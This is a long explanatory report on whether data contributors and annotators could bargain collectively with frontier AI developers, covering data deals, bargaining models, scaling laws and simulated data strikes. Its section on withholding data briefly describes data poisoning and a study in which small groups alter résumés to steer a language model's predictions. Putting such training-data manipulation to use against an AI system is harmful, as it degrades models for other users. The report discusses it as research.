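# Can Collective Bargaining by Data Contributors and Annotators Check Frontier AI Developers?

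## Who supplies AI developers, and what it would mean for them to bargain together

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Frontier developers, the companies that build these models, depend on two groups of outsiders. Data contributors are people whose writing, music, pictures, code, posts or recorded activity a developer uses to train a model, whether or not anyone pays them. Annotators are paid to label data, write example answers, and rate or correct a model's output.

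Collective bargaining means negotiating through a common representative instead of one by one. Workers have long used it to settle wages and conditions with employers. Since 2018 a loose group of economists, computer scientists and campaigners has proposed that the suppliers of AI developers do the same. Some mainly want suppliers to get a share of the money. Others hope that people who control an ingredient of AI could restrain the companies that build it. The two aims need to be considered separately, because a supplier can win a better price and still have no say in what the customer makes.

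### Material for pre-training

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text and other media, then post-train it, shaping its behaviour with examples, ratings and graded tasks. EU law requires developers to publish an outline of their training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a fair picture of the usual sources. OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. These came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages; from OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot; from partners' archives and private datasets; and from people using ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to opt-outs. OpenAI also used synthetic data, which AI models generate, and data that it and its vendors created, some of it with "experienced professionals". Anthropic's *Public Summary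 of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists much the same sources and adds physical texts it acquired.

Developers collect most web material without a contract. Their crawlers copy what a site leaves open, and the main way to object is robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers to keep out. The site's operator controls that file, and people who post on a forum or write for a newspaper usually have no say in it. OpenAI states that it "does not pursue partnerships solely for access to publicly available data". In other words, it will make deals for closed archives, metadata and the right to display a partner's content, but it expects to use the open web without paying.

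When AI developers pay for data, the money usually goes to an intermediary. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) collected 73 publicly known data deals, with OpenAI the buyer in 24. Only six of the 73 mentioned any revenue share for the people who made the material. The price was public in just 16 of the deals, so the actual payments could look rather different. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) found that 7 of 24 major deals paid the original creator, a higher share from a smaller set. It attributes the exclusion of other creators to scale, because a single author has too little material for a developer to bother making a deal.

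The known terms vary a good deal. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years, and Google pays Reddit $60 million a year. The volunteers who wrote Reddit's posts got nothing from its data licences, according to Jia and colleagues. But HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title and split the fee evenly with the authors.

Most data contributors who wanted to negotiate terms would have to bargain with someone other than the developer. A journalist or novelist would face a publisher, a screenwriter or actor a studio, and a forum user a platform. People who chat with a model do have a direct agreement with the developer, but the developer writes it. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a recent practice of revising terms of service to force consent to training. It also raises the possibility that publishers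 may not have much power either, if the AI industry can do without licences altogether.

### Judgments for post-training

Annotators usually work through a vendor, which sells their work to developers. Silva's investigation for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, found at least 30 such vendors working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some, like Appen and TELUS Digital, are outsourcing companies that typically employ or contract their workers. Others, like Scale AI and Mercor, are platforms where a large pool of people takes on work by the project or task. When annotators have gone to court, Google and Meta have denied being their employer and named the vendor instead.

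Developers nonetheless set terms indirectly. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the technical document released with the model), Anthropic wrote that it engages workers through "data work platforms" to choose between answers, evaluate safety and deliberately attack the model to find its faults. According to the passage, which ConductAtlas reproduces, Anthropic's procurement contracts contain the standards for those workers' welfare, but the system card does not disclose them. Annotators' conditions thus depend partly on contracts they have not signed and probably cannot read.

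An annotator may not know whose model she is training. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a woman who lost her content-marketing work to AI and then took a job through Mercor. She wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria. Managers called the customer only "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later.

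A union that bargained with the vendor Mercor alone could make only limited gains. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from developers of foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. The company already pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. The remaining third leaves room for better pay, but Mercor's clients, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, decide what to train and when to release it.

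Some people are at the end of both chains. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that expert annotators now include underemployed writers and creatives. A freelance journalist may have supplied articles for pre-training without a contract and later supply ratings for post-training under one, with a different counterparty each time and no organisation that covers both roles.

### Three organisations and four concessions

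Suppliers could organise in three main ways. A data union pools its members' data, or their rights over it, and would negotiate its use on their behalf with a platform or a developer. A collecting society licenses the copyrights of many holders together, collects the fees and distributes them, as music societies have done for generations. A society that licensed AI training could deal directly with the developer. An annotator union is a labour union, whose members sell their work and can strike as a last resort. It would normally bargain with the vendor. Writers' and actors' guilds are also labour unions, but they bargain with studios.

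What any of these bodies might win falls under four heads, and they differ greatly in how far they would check a developer.

Payment is the simplest thing to bargain over. Journalists at Le Monde get 25 per cent of the newspaper's AI licensing revenue, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to union leverage and call a notable exception.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that an older collective agreement gives workers in Belgian banking and insurance a right to notice. They are entitled to written information and consultation when new technology will significantly affect their jobs. The training summaries required by EU law also give notice, but it is limited. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI accountability research group AIAL, reports that no developer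 named the specific websites it had crawled, although the official template asks for them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries are also not due until the day the model goes on the EU market, by which time the developer has usually done most of the training.

Consent is the power to refuse the use of one's own work or likeness. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) records that SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, negotiated consent safeguards and pay for the use of performers' digital replicas.

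Limits on use restrict what a company trains or deploys, regardless of who supplied the material. For example, agreements won by the NewsGuild, a North American union of journalists, require human oversight of AI-assisted journalism. But these agreements bind news publishers, which are customers for AI, rather than the companies that make the models.

A limit on use is the hardest of the four to win because a developer that promises not to train or release a certain kind of system gives up a product. A company can pay its suppliers, publish its sources and honour every individual refusal, and still build nearly the same model and sell it for the same purposes. An individual refusal removes only one person's work, and similar work is generally available. A limit on use also has to cover material from people outside the group, and someone has to be able to verify compliance inside the company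 long after the suppliers have handed over their data.

In its 2023 agreement, the Writers Guild of America won terms that barred studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. The agreement did not settle whether studios may train models on writers' scripts. The Guild was an established union that negotiated directly with the studios, and an annotator or a forum user would start from a much weaker position.

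### From "data as labor" to bargaining over information

The modern proposal starts with *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* by Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018). They criticised the arrangement in which people get online services free and give up their data for free. They argued that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of consumption that belongs to whoever collects it, and they wanted society to treat it as labour that users perform and companies ought to pay for.

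Their explanation for the price of zero was monopsony, the power of a dominant buyer to hold down what it pays because sellers have nowhere better to go. The evidence came from a neighbouring market. Experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, varied pay at random and found that the supply of work responded weakly: a 10 per cent pay cut would lose an employer well under 10 per cent of the work. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues inferred that Google and Facebook must have far more power still. That is plausible, but the experiments measured small employers of paid workers, and the authors' own study of search users was unfinished. (Two of the five worked at Microsoft, a company that the paper suggests might gain from the change.)

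They looked to competition, government and a "data labor union" for a counterweight. In their book *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl proposed that such a union bargain for its members, certify the quality of their data and help them develop their careers. If talks failed, it could call on its members to stop using Facebook or Google for a day. Netkwesties' *Collective representation with first data labor union* describes a union that took its concept from the book and planned a meeting for June 2018. Its modest first aim was to make platform users more aware of their own value.

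Platform users produce new data every day and can, in principle, stop. Generative AI extended the problem to writers, researchers and artists whose work developers had already copied from the web. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) covers this larger group.

1. Copying information costs almost nothing. Competition pushes a price down to the cost of supplying one more unit, so the competitive price of information falls towards zero.
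2. People have therefore earned a return on information only where something interfered with competition: intellectual property, secrecy, public funding, monopoly, or the sheer difficulty of extracting anything useful from a mass of material.
3. AI makes the extraction easy, including the extraction of whatever copyright does not protect in an otherwise protected work.
4. The gains go to those with enough capital to exploit information at scale. Everyone else has less reason to produce it, or more reason to hide it.
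5. Producers therefore need trusted representatives who hold the information of large groups and release it to AI companies on negotiated terms.

The proposed terms include constraints on downstream applications, reporting requirements and future compensation. The arrangement also covers consent, because a representative who can release information can also decline to. The abstract of the final version emphasises "small-to-medium sized producers", among which it includes both individual journalists and news organisations.

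The opening steps are standard economics of information. The fourth is a sweeping forecast; Vincent and colleagues go as far as a "capital singularity", in which wealth and information end up with very few actors or even one. The collective part of the last step has some independent theoretical support. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models workers whose expertise a firm's AI can learn. If each worker owns her own data, the data one worker provides strengthens the firm against all the others, and everybody may end up worse off. Collective ownership removes the problem. The paper is a preliminary draft about workers inside a firm, but the mechanism carries over readily to authors who license their books one at a time.

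The five steps do not establish that representatives could make a developer listen. Information is no longer scarce to a company that has already copied it. Vincent and colleagues recognize this problem and tell producers to license and distribute their work in ways that keep AI companies from training on it through "backdoor access". Whether that gives producers any power depends on what the developer could do without a deal.

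They also consider two other ways to prevent the concentration of power: regulation and open models. They argue that regulation from above is not enough because AI companies have the political capital to resist it, rules adapt slowly and leave gaps, and governments would have to coordinate across borders. They also doubt that regulation without bargaining could restore the incentive to produce information that matters to a particular community or place. They argue that open models, which anyone can download and run, are also not enough if the best closed models stay ahead, or if making money from an open model still takes a lot of capital. The first concern about open models has since weakened because, as AIAL noted, some Chinese open-weight models had a reputation for matching American ones by August 2026. The argument against relying on open models now depends mostly on the need for capital.

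Vincent and colleagues argue against relying on regulation, but their own plan needs some. Producers who jointly set terms risk prosecution as a cartel, so the plan asks competition authorities for a "safe harbor", an assurance that such bargaining is lawful. Vincent's recap that November in his newsletter, Data Leverage, *How collective bargaining for information, public AI, and HCI research all fit*, presents clear antitrust rules as the immediate request. AI companies with enough influence to block rules on AI may also be able to block a safe harbor. It may be easier to get than those rules, because it only gives suppliers permission and puts no duty on developers. But needing it makes collective bargaining dependent on the state from the start, and a poor substitute for regulation in any country where AI companies can already block regulation.

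## What gives a group bargaining power over a developer

A developer that can do nearly as well without a group's material has little reason to pay for it, and even less to accept conditions. Economists usually make this point with John Nash's 1950 model of bargaining. The same reasoning applies to data unions, collecting societies and labour unions.

### The fee as a share of the loss

Each side has an outside option, which is what it gets without a deal. The surplus from agreeing is what the deal is worth minus both outside options. Nash's solution is the fee that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and it splits the surplus in half if they are equally strong. A group that would earn nothing without a deal therefore gets half of what the developer would lose if the group refused.

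If a model is worth 100 to a developer with a group's data and 60 without it, the group's refusal would cost the developer 40. An even split of that amount gives the group a fee of 20. If the developer then finds a substitute that raises the model's value without the data to 90, the fee falls to 5, even though the group's work is just as good.

Income that members could earn elsewhere can raise the fee, but only if the deal would make them give it up. Money from a second AI company usually doesn't meet this condition. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that most data licences are non-exclusive, so members can collect from both companies.

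*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi et al., 2026) applies Nash's model to an intermediary that negotiates with an AI firm for all its creators at once. It replaces the even split with a share, α, that goes to the creators. An intermediary with a high α can pay creators well and still leave the firm better off than with no deal. But the model assumes α, which represents the intermediary's bargaining strength, and doesn't explain how creators would gain that strength. The developer's loss from a refusal is easier to analyse.

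### Why coverage matters more than organisation

In a simple model, 100 contributors do equally useful work, and the work of any n of them is worth 10√n to a developer. Returns diminish, so the first contributor adds 10 and the hundredth about 0.5. The work of all 100 is worth 100. The model assumes that the contributors' outside options are worth nothing, that the two sides split the gains evenly, and that whoever is bargaining faces a developer that already has everyone else's work.

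| Members in the group | Developer's loss if they refuse | Group's fee | Same people bargaining singly | Fee per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5.13 | 2.57 | 2.51 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 29.3 | 14.6 | 12.5 | 0.29 |
| 90 | 68.4 | 34.2 | 22.6 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 |

Organising ten contributors raises their income by 2 per cent, organising half of them raises it by 17 per cent, and organising all of them doubles it, from about 25 to 50. Most of the benefit comes when the last few members join, because until then the developer can still use the work of people outside the group.

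Coverage, the share of the usable supply that a group controls, therefore matters far more than organisation itself. The number of members is a poor guide to bargaining power. The same group of ten sees its fee drop from 2.57 to 0.25 when there are 10,000 contributors instead of 100.

AI companies often argue that any one work matters little. The Data Leverage Blog discussed Meta's argument that a single book is worth "0.06%" on benchmarks, and Mark Zuckerberg's view that a typical creator's work is individually worth too little to AI to make a difference. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) agrees with the general point, calling it well established that a single work's marginal value in a massive corpus is often close to zero. The table shows how contributions worth little individually can be worth much more together. Removing any one contributor reduces the value to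 the developer by half a per cent, while removing all of them eliminates it. The individual losses add up to only 50 per cent, so pricing contributors one at a time leaves out half the value of the material.

Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, reach a similar result in a different way. They represent works as points in a space and assume an AI system can produce anything in the region those points span. An output depends on a work if the system could not have produced it without that work. When two creators pool their claims, they can also claim outputs that depend on neither creator's work alone, because the system could produce them without one creator's work but not without both. However, Liang and Lu conjecture that any group of bounded size becomes negligible as the corpus grows, at least in fields where innovation is gradual. If so, a coalition in such a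 field would have to grow with the corpus to keep its bargaining power.

### What losing data does to a model

The square root is only a convenient shape. For evidence about real models one can turn to scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 language models for a 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla:

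L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the error that neither more parameters nor more data can reduce. (The α here is unrelated to the bargaining share above.) The last term, B/D^β, is the part of the error that comes from limited data. If a group withdraws a fraction f of the tokens, that term is multiplied by (1 − f)^−β, whatever the value of B.

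The 2022 paper gave β as 0.28, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the original data from a published chart, found that the optimiser used in the original fit had stopped too early, and estimated β at 0.37. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to two newer sets of training runs and got 0.24 and 0.31.

| Fit | β | Rise in data term after losing 10% of tokens | 50% | 90% |
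|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.28 | 3% | 21% | 91% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.37 | 4% | 29% | 132% |
| Videau and colleagues, 2026, first set | 0.24 | 3% | 18% | 74% |
| Videau and colleagues, 2026, second set | 0.31 | 3% | 24% | 104% |

Under every fit, a group with a tenth of the tokens has little effect on the data term. The fits' results differ only in the right-hand column.

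These percentages also overstate the contributors' bargaining power, because the data term is a small part of the total error. With the 2024 estimates and 10 trillion tokens, it is about 0.04, against a floor of 1.82. Losing nine tenths of the tokens would raise it to about 0.09. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the runs used to fit the formula, the largest of which used 500 billion tokens. The formula also doesn't relate error to revenue, and a small difference in error may still matter a great deal to companies competing for the same customers.

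The 90 per cent column is also doubtful because Videau and colleagues show that the formula goes wrong when a model has very little or very much data for its size. A mass withdrawal would push a developer towards having very little. Their replacement formula lets model size and data interact, so it has no separate term that gives the effect of data alone.

### Making less data go further

A developer that loses data can train on the rest more than once. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text and found that a token on its second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. So if contributors withdrew half the data and the developer trained on the other half twice, it would have the equivalent of at least 93 per cent of the original data. With β at 0.28, the data term would rise by about 2 per cent,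 compared with 21 per cent if the developer trained on the remaining half only once.

Each further pass over the same data helps less. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes at about 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The main experiments used models of at most 361 million parameters, far smaller than frontier models, and larger models may benefit less from repetition, which would weaken the developer's position. When Chai and Xiong held the text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise reports that larger models overfit faster on repeated data, learning its quirks at the expense of general patterns. But strong weight decay, a standard setting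 that keeps a model's parameters small, cut the overfitting by about 70 per cent.

Developers can also use more computing power to get more out of each token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that two improved training recipes were 2.29 and 5.17 times as data-efficient as the standard one. At the higher figure, a developer could lose four fifths of its data and still match the standard recipe trained on all of it. These estimates describe the best result each recipe could reach with unlimited computing, on only 200 million tokens. But if extra computing can make up for a group's refusal, the developer loses only what that computing costs, and the fee the group negotiates is a share of that cost.

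### When one token cannot stand in for another

This arithmetic treats tokens as interchangeable, which is a bad assumption for some suppliers. If all the speakers of a language that makes up one token in a thousand withdrew their writing, the overall data term would rise by only about 0.03 per cent, but the developer would have almost nothing left from which to learn that language. A small group can therefore have high coverage of a small market, and can bargain over whether the model serves that market well, though hardly over the model as a whole.

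News is also hard to replace because it goes out of date. Dai and colleagues treat training data as a stock that loses value at a steady rate unless new material arrives, so a developer can't rely on its archive forever. For example, old articles can't be used to answer a question about yesterday's election. But other outlets may have covered the same election, so a single newspaper's refusal may do the developer little harm.

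Expert work is scarce because someone has to produce it to order. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws* notes that datasets for particular domains are often orders of magnitude smaller than what a developer has the compute to train on. In post-training, a few thousand well-chosen examples can matter more than one would expect from their token count, so a pre-training scaling law is the wrong tool for valuing them.

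Liang and Lu's general rule is that works with many similar works soon become dispensable, while those with few can remain essential. If creative work in a field mostly advances gradually, a model can eventually produce nearly every output without relying on any given work. If breakthroughs keep occurring, some works stay essential no matter how large the corpus gets. They suggest that genre fiction may be the first kind of field and avant-garde art the second.

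Being hard to replace helps suppliers much less when they can only accept or refuse a posted price than when they can negotiate. Dai and colleagues find that irreplaceable creators may not do best when an AI firm sets the prices. In their model, the most original creators put in about half the effort that would be best for society, compared with about 79 per cent in a large market of conventional creators. The firm buys less original work to hold down its price. It gains little by holding down the price of conventional work, which overlaps so heavily that society needs little extra effort from its creators anyway. In a second version of the model, the firm cannot tell the two kinds of creator apart and pays them all one price, which need not rise even when original work becomes scarce.

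### What the developer can use instead

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe public datasets, such as Common Crawl and the Protein Data Bank, as substitutes that hold down prices in private data markets. In the running example, if the developer can also use a free archive as useful as another 100 contributors, its model is worth 141 with the group and 100 without it. The group's total fee then falls from 50 to about 21, even if all 100 members stay united, because they now cover half of the supply instead of all of it.

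Synthetic data also weakens a group's bargaining power. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas judge that it can replace human data to some extent but not fully, particularly for unusual cases and new domains, and they stress that nobody has yet measured how the trade-off varies by task. In post-training, developers can replace some annotators' judgments with feedback from another AI. However, Dai and colleagues show theoretically that if creators rely on AI and all their work comes to share its biases, even an unlimited supply of that work improves a model only up to a ceiling. How close today's models are to such a ceiling is an empirical question that can't be settled by theory.

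Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a problem for suppliers even after they have won a deal. Vincent and colleagues, who argue for collective bargaining, observe that AI labs try to train on the output of leading models. A developer that never signed a deal could get much of the benefit of the group's data by distilling the model of one that did. The group would therefore need its licensee to stop others from distilling its model. The two sides' interests align on this term, because the licensee does not want to subsidise its competitors either.

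Deleting a file from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the effect of deleting data depends on whether regulators can make companies retrain or delete their models. It cites one precedent, a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Without such an order, a developer that refuses a group's terms can keep using its existing model.

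This makes time important to the bargain. Suppose the 100 contributors have already supplied their work, which loses a fifth of its usefulness each year. If they stop contributing, the developer loses nothing on the first day, but its model is worth 89 after one year and 72 after three, instead of 100. The threat is therefore serious if the group can hold out for three years, but very weak if its members need the money by next month.

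### Externalities, free riders and holdouts

Suppose two reporters cover the same council meeting. Either report alone is worth 10 to a developer, and the two together are worth 11. If the reporters bargain separately, each can threaten a loss of only 1, because the developer can still buy the other's report, so each gets half of that, 0.50. If they bargain together, they can threaten a loss of 11 and get 5.50 between them.

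One person's data can reveal information about others, who have no say in its sale. Economists call this a data externality. Acemoglu and co-authors, in *Too Much Data*, and Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan studied it for personal data. Dai and colleagues summarise these studies as finding that the externality leads people to share more data than is best for society. People have little reason to withhold information that their friends have already revealed. A common representative can take this effect into account, provided it represents most of the people whose data overlap.

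Getting contributors and annotators to join is the hard part. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people in a large group will often leave the work to others, because each person's contribution makes almost no difference and everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. His remedies were compulsion or benefits reserved for members.

The numerical example shows that breaking ranks can be tempting, because the more complete a refusal is, the more a developer will pay the first person to end it. Suppose 99 contributors refuse and one is still willing to sell. Her contribution lets the developer build a model worth 10 instead of no model at all, so she can ask for 5, ten times her share of a united group's fee. If ten members leave and sign separately, the fee for the remaining 90 is 34, almost a third less than the 50 that all 100 could have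 had together.

Olson's free-rider problem is worse for some concessions than for others. A group can negotiate payment, notice and consent for its members alone, but it can't restrict the benefits of a limit on use to them. If a union persuades a developer not to release a surveillance product, people who never paid dues benefit as much as those who did. A group that seeks such limits probably has to attract members with something else, most likely money.

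A holdout is someone who refuses a deal because it can't go ahead without her. She has this power only when the inputs are useless apart. Suppose a developer needs two archives that are worth 100 together and nothing separately. If the owners negotiate separately, each can threaten a loss of 100 and ask for 50, which leaves the developer with nothing, so any additional cost would prevent the deal. If they negotiate jointly, they ask for 50 in total. Joint negotiation therefore lowers the price when inputs complement each other and raises it when they can replace each other. Rights in a single film or recording can be complementary, because several people may each own a part. Works in a large text corpus are mostly replaceable, so a developer that can't agree with one novelist leaves out her novels.

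### What a paid group wants

Even a group with high coverage and loyal members might not use its power to restrain a developer. If the group gets a share of revenue, its income grows with the developer's sales, and a safety limit that cut those sales by a fifth would cut the group's income by a fifth. The group might therefore have a financial reason to favor more deployment even if the public wanted it slowed.

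*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a version of this problem on a content platform such as Shutterstock. Customers can buy a creator's picture or generate one with an AI that the platform trained on creators' pictures. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it must make sure creators keep selling pictures, because a creator who sells nothing will leave and take her data with her. If the platform shares its AI revenue with creators, it can raise the price of their pictures and let customers switch to the AI, because the weaker of the two creators in the paper's economic model will stay only to supply data.

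The AI displaces more human work in the second regime, even though it is no better or cheaper. Both creators earn more than they would without compensation, and consumers are worse off. As the AI improves, the creators' sales shrink further, and they earn more from supplying data to the AI that replaces their work.

The result doesn't transfer directly to frontier developers. In this model, a creator who leaves the platform withdraws her data and the AI gets worse. Most data contributors lack that power once a developer has trained on their work. The creators in the model also decide individually, with no union. But the change in their interests doesn't depend on either assumption, because anyone who lives on a share of AI revenue has a reason to want that revenue to grow.

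A group that receives a royalty has a motive to watch the developer closely, but also a motive to object when somebody proposes to slow it down. A fixed payment would remove the motive to object, but Jia and colleagues point out that once a buyer has paid creators off, they have no further financial stake in policing misuse of their data.

But a group can bargain for more than money, as Vincent and colleagues propose. Members may care about privacy or the future of their profession, and they can instruct their representatives to bargain over these too. Nash's model can include such terms. In the earlier example, the united group received a fee of 50. If it wants a limit on use that would reduce the model's value to the developer from 100 to 80, and its members value that limit at 30, the two sides do best to include it. The group then gets the limit and a fee of 25, and each side ends up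 5 better off than under the deal for money alone.

If the members value the limit at only 10, the final agreement won't include it, because it costs the developer more than it is worth to the members. Only the members' own valuation counts, so even a limit that would spare everyone else a loss of 1,000 is left out unless the members care enough about those people to give up some of their own pay.

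## Data strikes and data unions: withholding data without a court or an employer

Most people whose posts, clicks and ratings feed AI systems have no employer to bargain with and little prospect of a lawsuit. They can still change what data a company gets, and some tried this well before generative AI. *Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) mentions a 2009 users' strike over the terms of service at Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and a 2015 mass revolt on Reddit over an employee's dismissal.

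### Withholding data, deleting it, or giving it to a competitor

In *Data Leverage*, Vincent and colleagues describe the main tactics. In a data strike, people withhold new data or delete old data. In "conscious data contribution", they give their data to a competitor of the company they want to influence. In data poisoning, they supply misleading data so that the company's system learns the wrong things.

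People give up less in a data strike than in a boycott. They can keep buying from Amazon, for example, and just stop writing reviews. But strikers often get a worse service, because a system can't personalise anything for them without data about them. Strikers who want their old data deleted also need a legal right to deletion.

Giving data to a competitor requires the least of people because they can keep using the old service, though they need a practical way to export their data. Poisoning data is the most demanding option, since it takes time and often technical skill, may be illegal, and makes the service worse for other users. If the company finds and removes the bad data, the effect is the same as that of a strike.

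Many people seem willing to change how they use technology in protest. Vincent and colleagues cite a survey in which 30 per cent of respondents had already stopped or changed their use of a technology for this reason, and half were interested in doing so.

### A simulated strike against film recommendations

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes and boycotts against a film recommendation system. They used two public datasets from MovieLens, one with 1 million ratings from 6,040 people and one with 20 million ratings. They removed the ratings of randomly chosen groups of users, retrained the system, and measured how many of the films people had rated four stars or higher appeared at the top of their recommendations. Strikers kept using the system as anonymous guests and saw films ranked by average rating, while boycotters stopped using it.

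With everybody's data, the smaller system found 77.4 per cent of the well-liked films. A boycott by 30 per cent of users cut this to 53.9 per cent, while a data strike of the same size cut it only to 76.7. That small drop was still half of what personalisation had added, since ranking films by average rating already finds about 76.0 per cent. A strike by 37.5 per cent of users reduced the system's accuracy to that of an algorithm from 1999.

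Strikes did less damage in the larger dataset. A strike by 30 per cent of its users, about 41,400 people, removed 37 per cent of the benefit of personalisation, and most of that loss fell on the strikers. Non-strikers lost 4.2 per cent of the benefit, compared with 25.4 per cent in the smaller dataset. A strike in the larger dataset would have needed 77 per cent of users to cause non-strikers the same loss.

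These findings are discouraging for anyone planning a strike against a frontier developer. Strikers made their own recommendations worse, but pre-training has no close equivalent to that harm, because a person who stops posting on the web gets much the same chatbot as everyone else. The harm to other users does carry over, but it shrank as the dataset grew.

When the strikers belonged to one group, accuracy fell more for others in that group than for everyone else. When half of the women in the smaller dataset went on strike, accuracy for the other women fell by 0.38 per cent, about four times as much as for everyone else. For fans of horror films, the ratio was about seven. A targeted strike might therefore give a competitor an opening in one part of the market, but it harms the strikers' own peers most.

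A strike on this scale would also need a huge number of people. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* put 30 per cent of Netflix's users at about 55 million subscribers.

### Helping a competitor

Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, simulated a large company with all the data and a small competitor with almost none. They measured how far donated data closed the gap:

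gap closed = (small company's performance − baseline) / (large company's performance − baseline)

The baseline is roughly what a system achieves with almost no data. For each of the four tasks tested, the table gives the share of users who had to take part, or the share of data if the dataset did not identify users.

| Task | To close 50% of the gap | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Pinterest images | 5% | 10% | 20% |
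| Predicting film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Classifying pictures | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Detecting toxic comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

Diminishing returns help donors because the first data a small company receives improves its system most. They also make a small strike nearly harmless to a large company. Adding a strike to the donation made little difference. When 30 per cent of users took part, deleting their data from the large company closed at most another 5 per cent of the gap.

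The table makes the small company look better because Vincent and Hecht tested each company on its own contributors. When they tested the two recommendation systems on a fixed group that included people who had given the small company no data, the small company's performance rose only in proportion to participation.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to frontier AI. The simulations used small models that are cheap to retrain, and Vincent and Hecht note that a model like GPT-3 may be too expensive to study this way. A company that receives donated data still has to pay for computing. It also has access to the same public web as its competitors, so donors can help it mainly with private material, such as their own conversations with chatbots.

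Donors would also be strengthening another AI company. The newcomer may offer them better terms, and the incumbent may improve its own terms to avoid losing customers. But strengthening a competitor could easily backfire as a way to restrain AI development.

### Changing data instead of withholding it

A strike needs a large share of users, but coordinated changes to data may not. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) modelled a group whose members agree on how to alter their own data so that a platform's system learns something the group wants. They tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing site, using a small language model that tagged each résumé with skills. Across more than 2,000 training runs, groups making up a very small fraction of the freelancers could steer the model's predictions.

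The paper's title refers to collective action, but the firm in its model doesn't negotiate. The firm trains on whatever data it receives, so the group achieves its goal without making a demand. To use this tactic as a bargaining threat, a group would have to reveal what it could do, and the company would then look for the altered data. Frontier developers also filter their data heavily, and their models do far more than tag résumés.

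Several groups acting at once can reduce each other's effectiveness. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports experiments with recommendation systems and classifiers based on language models. In some cases, a group that succeeded on its own became up to 75 per cent less effective when a second group pursued its own aim at the same time. This is a reason to form a single organisation, or at least for groups to communicate with each other.

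### What a language model loses when websites refuse

Outsiders can't afford to train a frontier model twice to see how a strike would affect it, but a smaller experiment comes fairly close. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages, and removed everything from sites that disallowed AI crawlers as of January 2025, which was 8 per cent of the tokens. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full collection and the other using what was left.

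The model with all the data averaged 42.5 across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the model without the refusing sites averaged 42.8. When Fan and colleagues removed another 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6. Performance did not drop even on questions about changing facts and political claims, where news ought to help. But the model without the refusing sites was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at resisting deliberately falsified claims.

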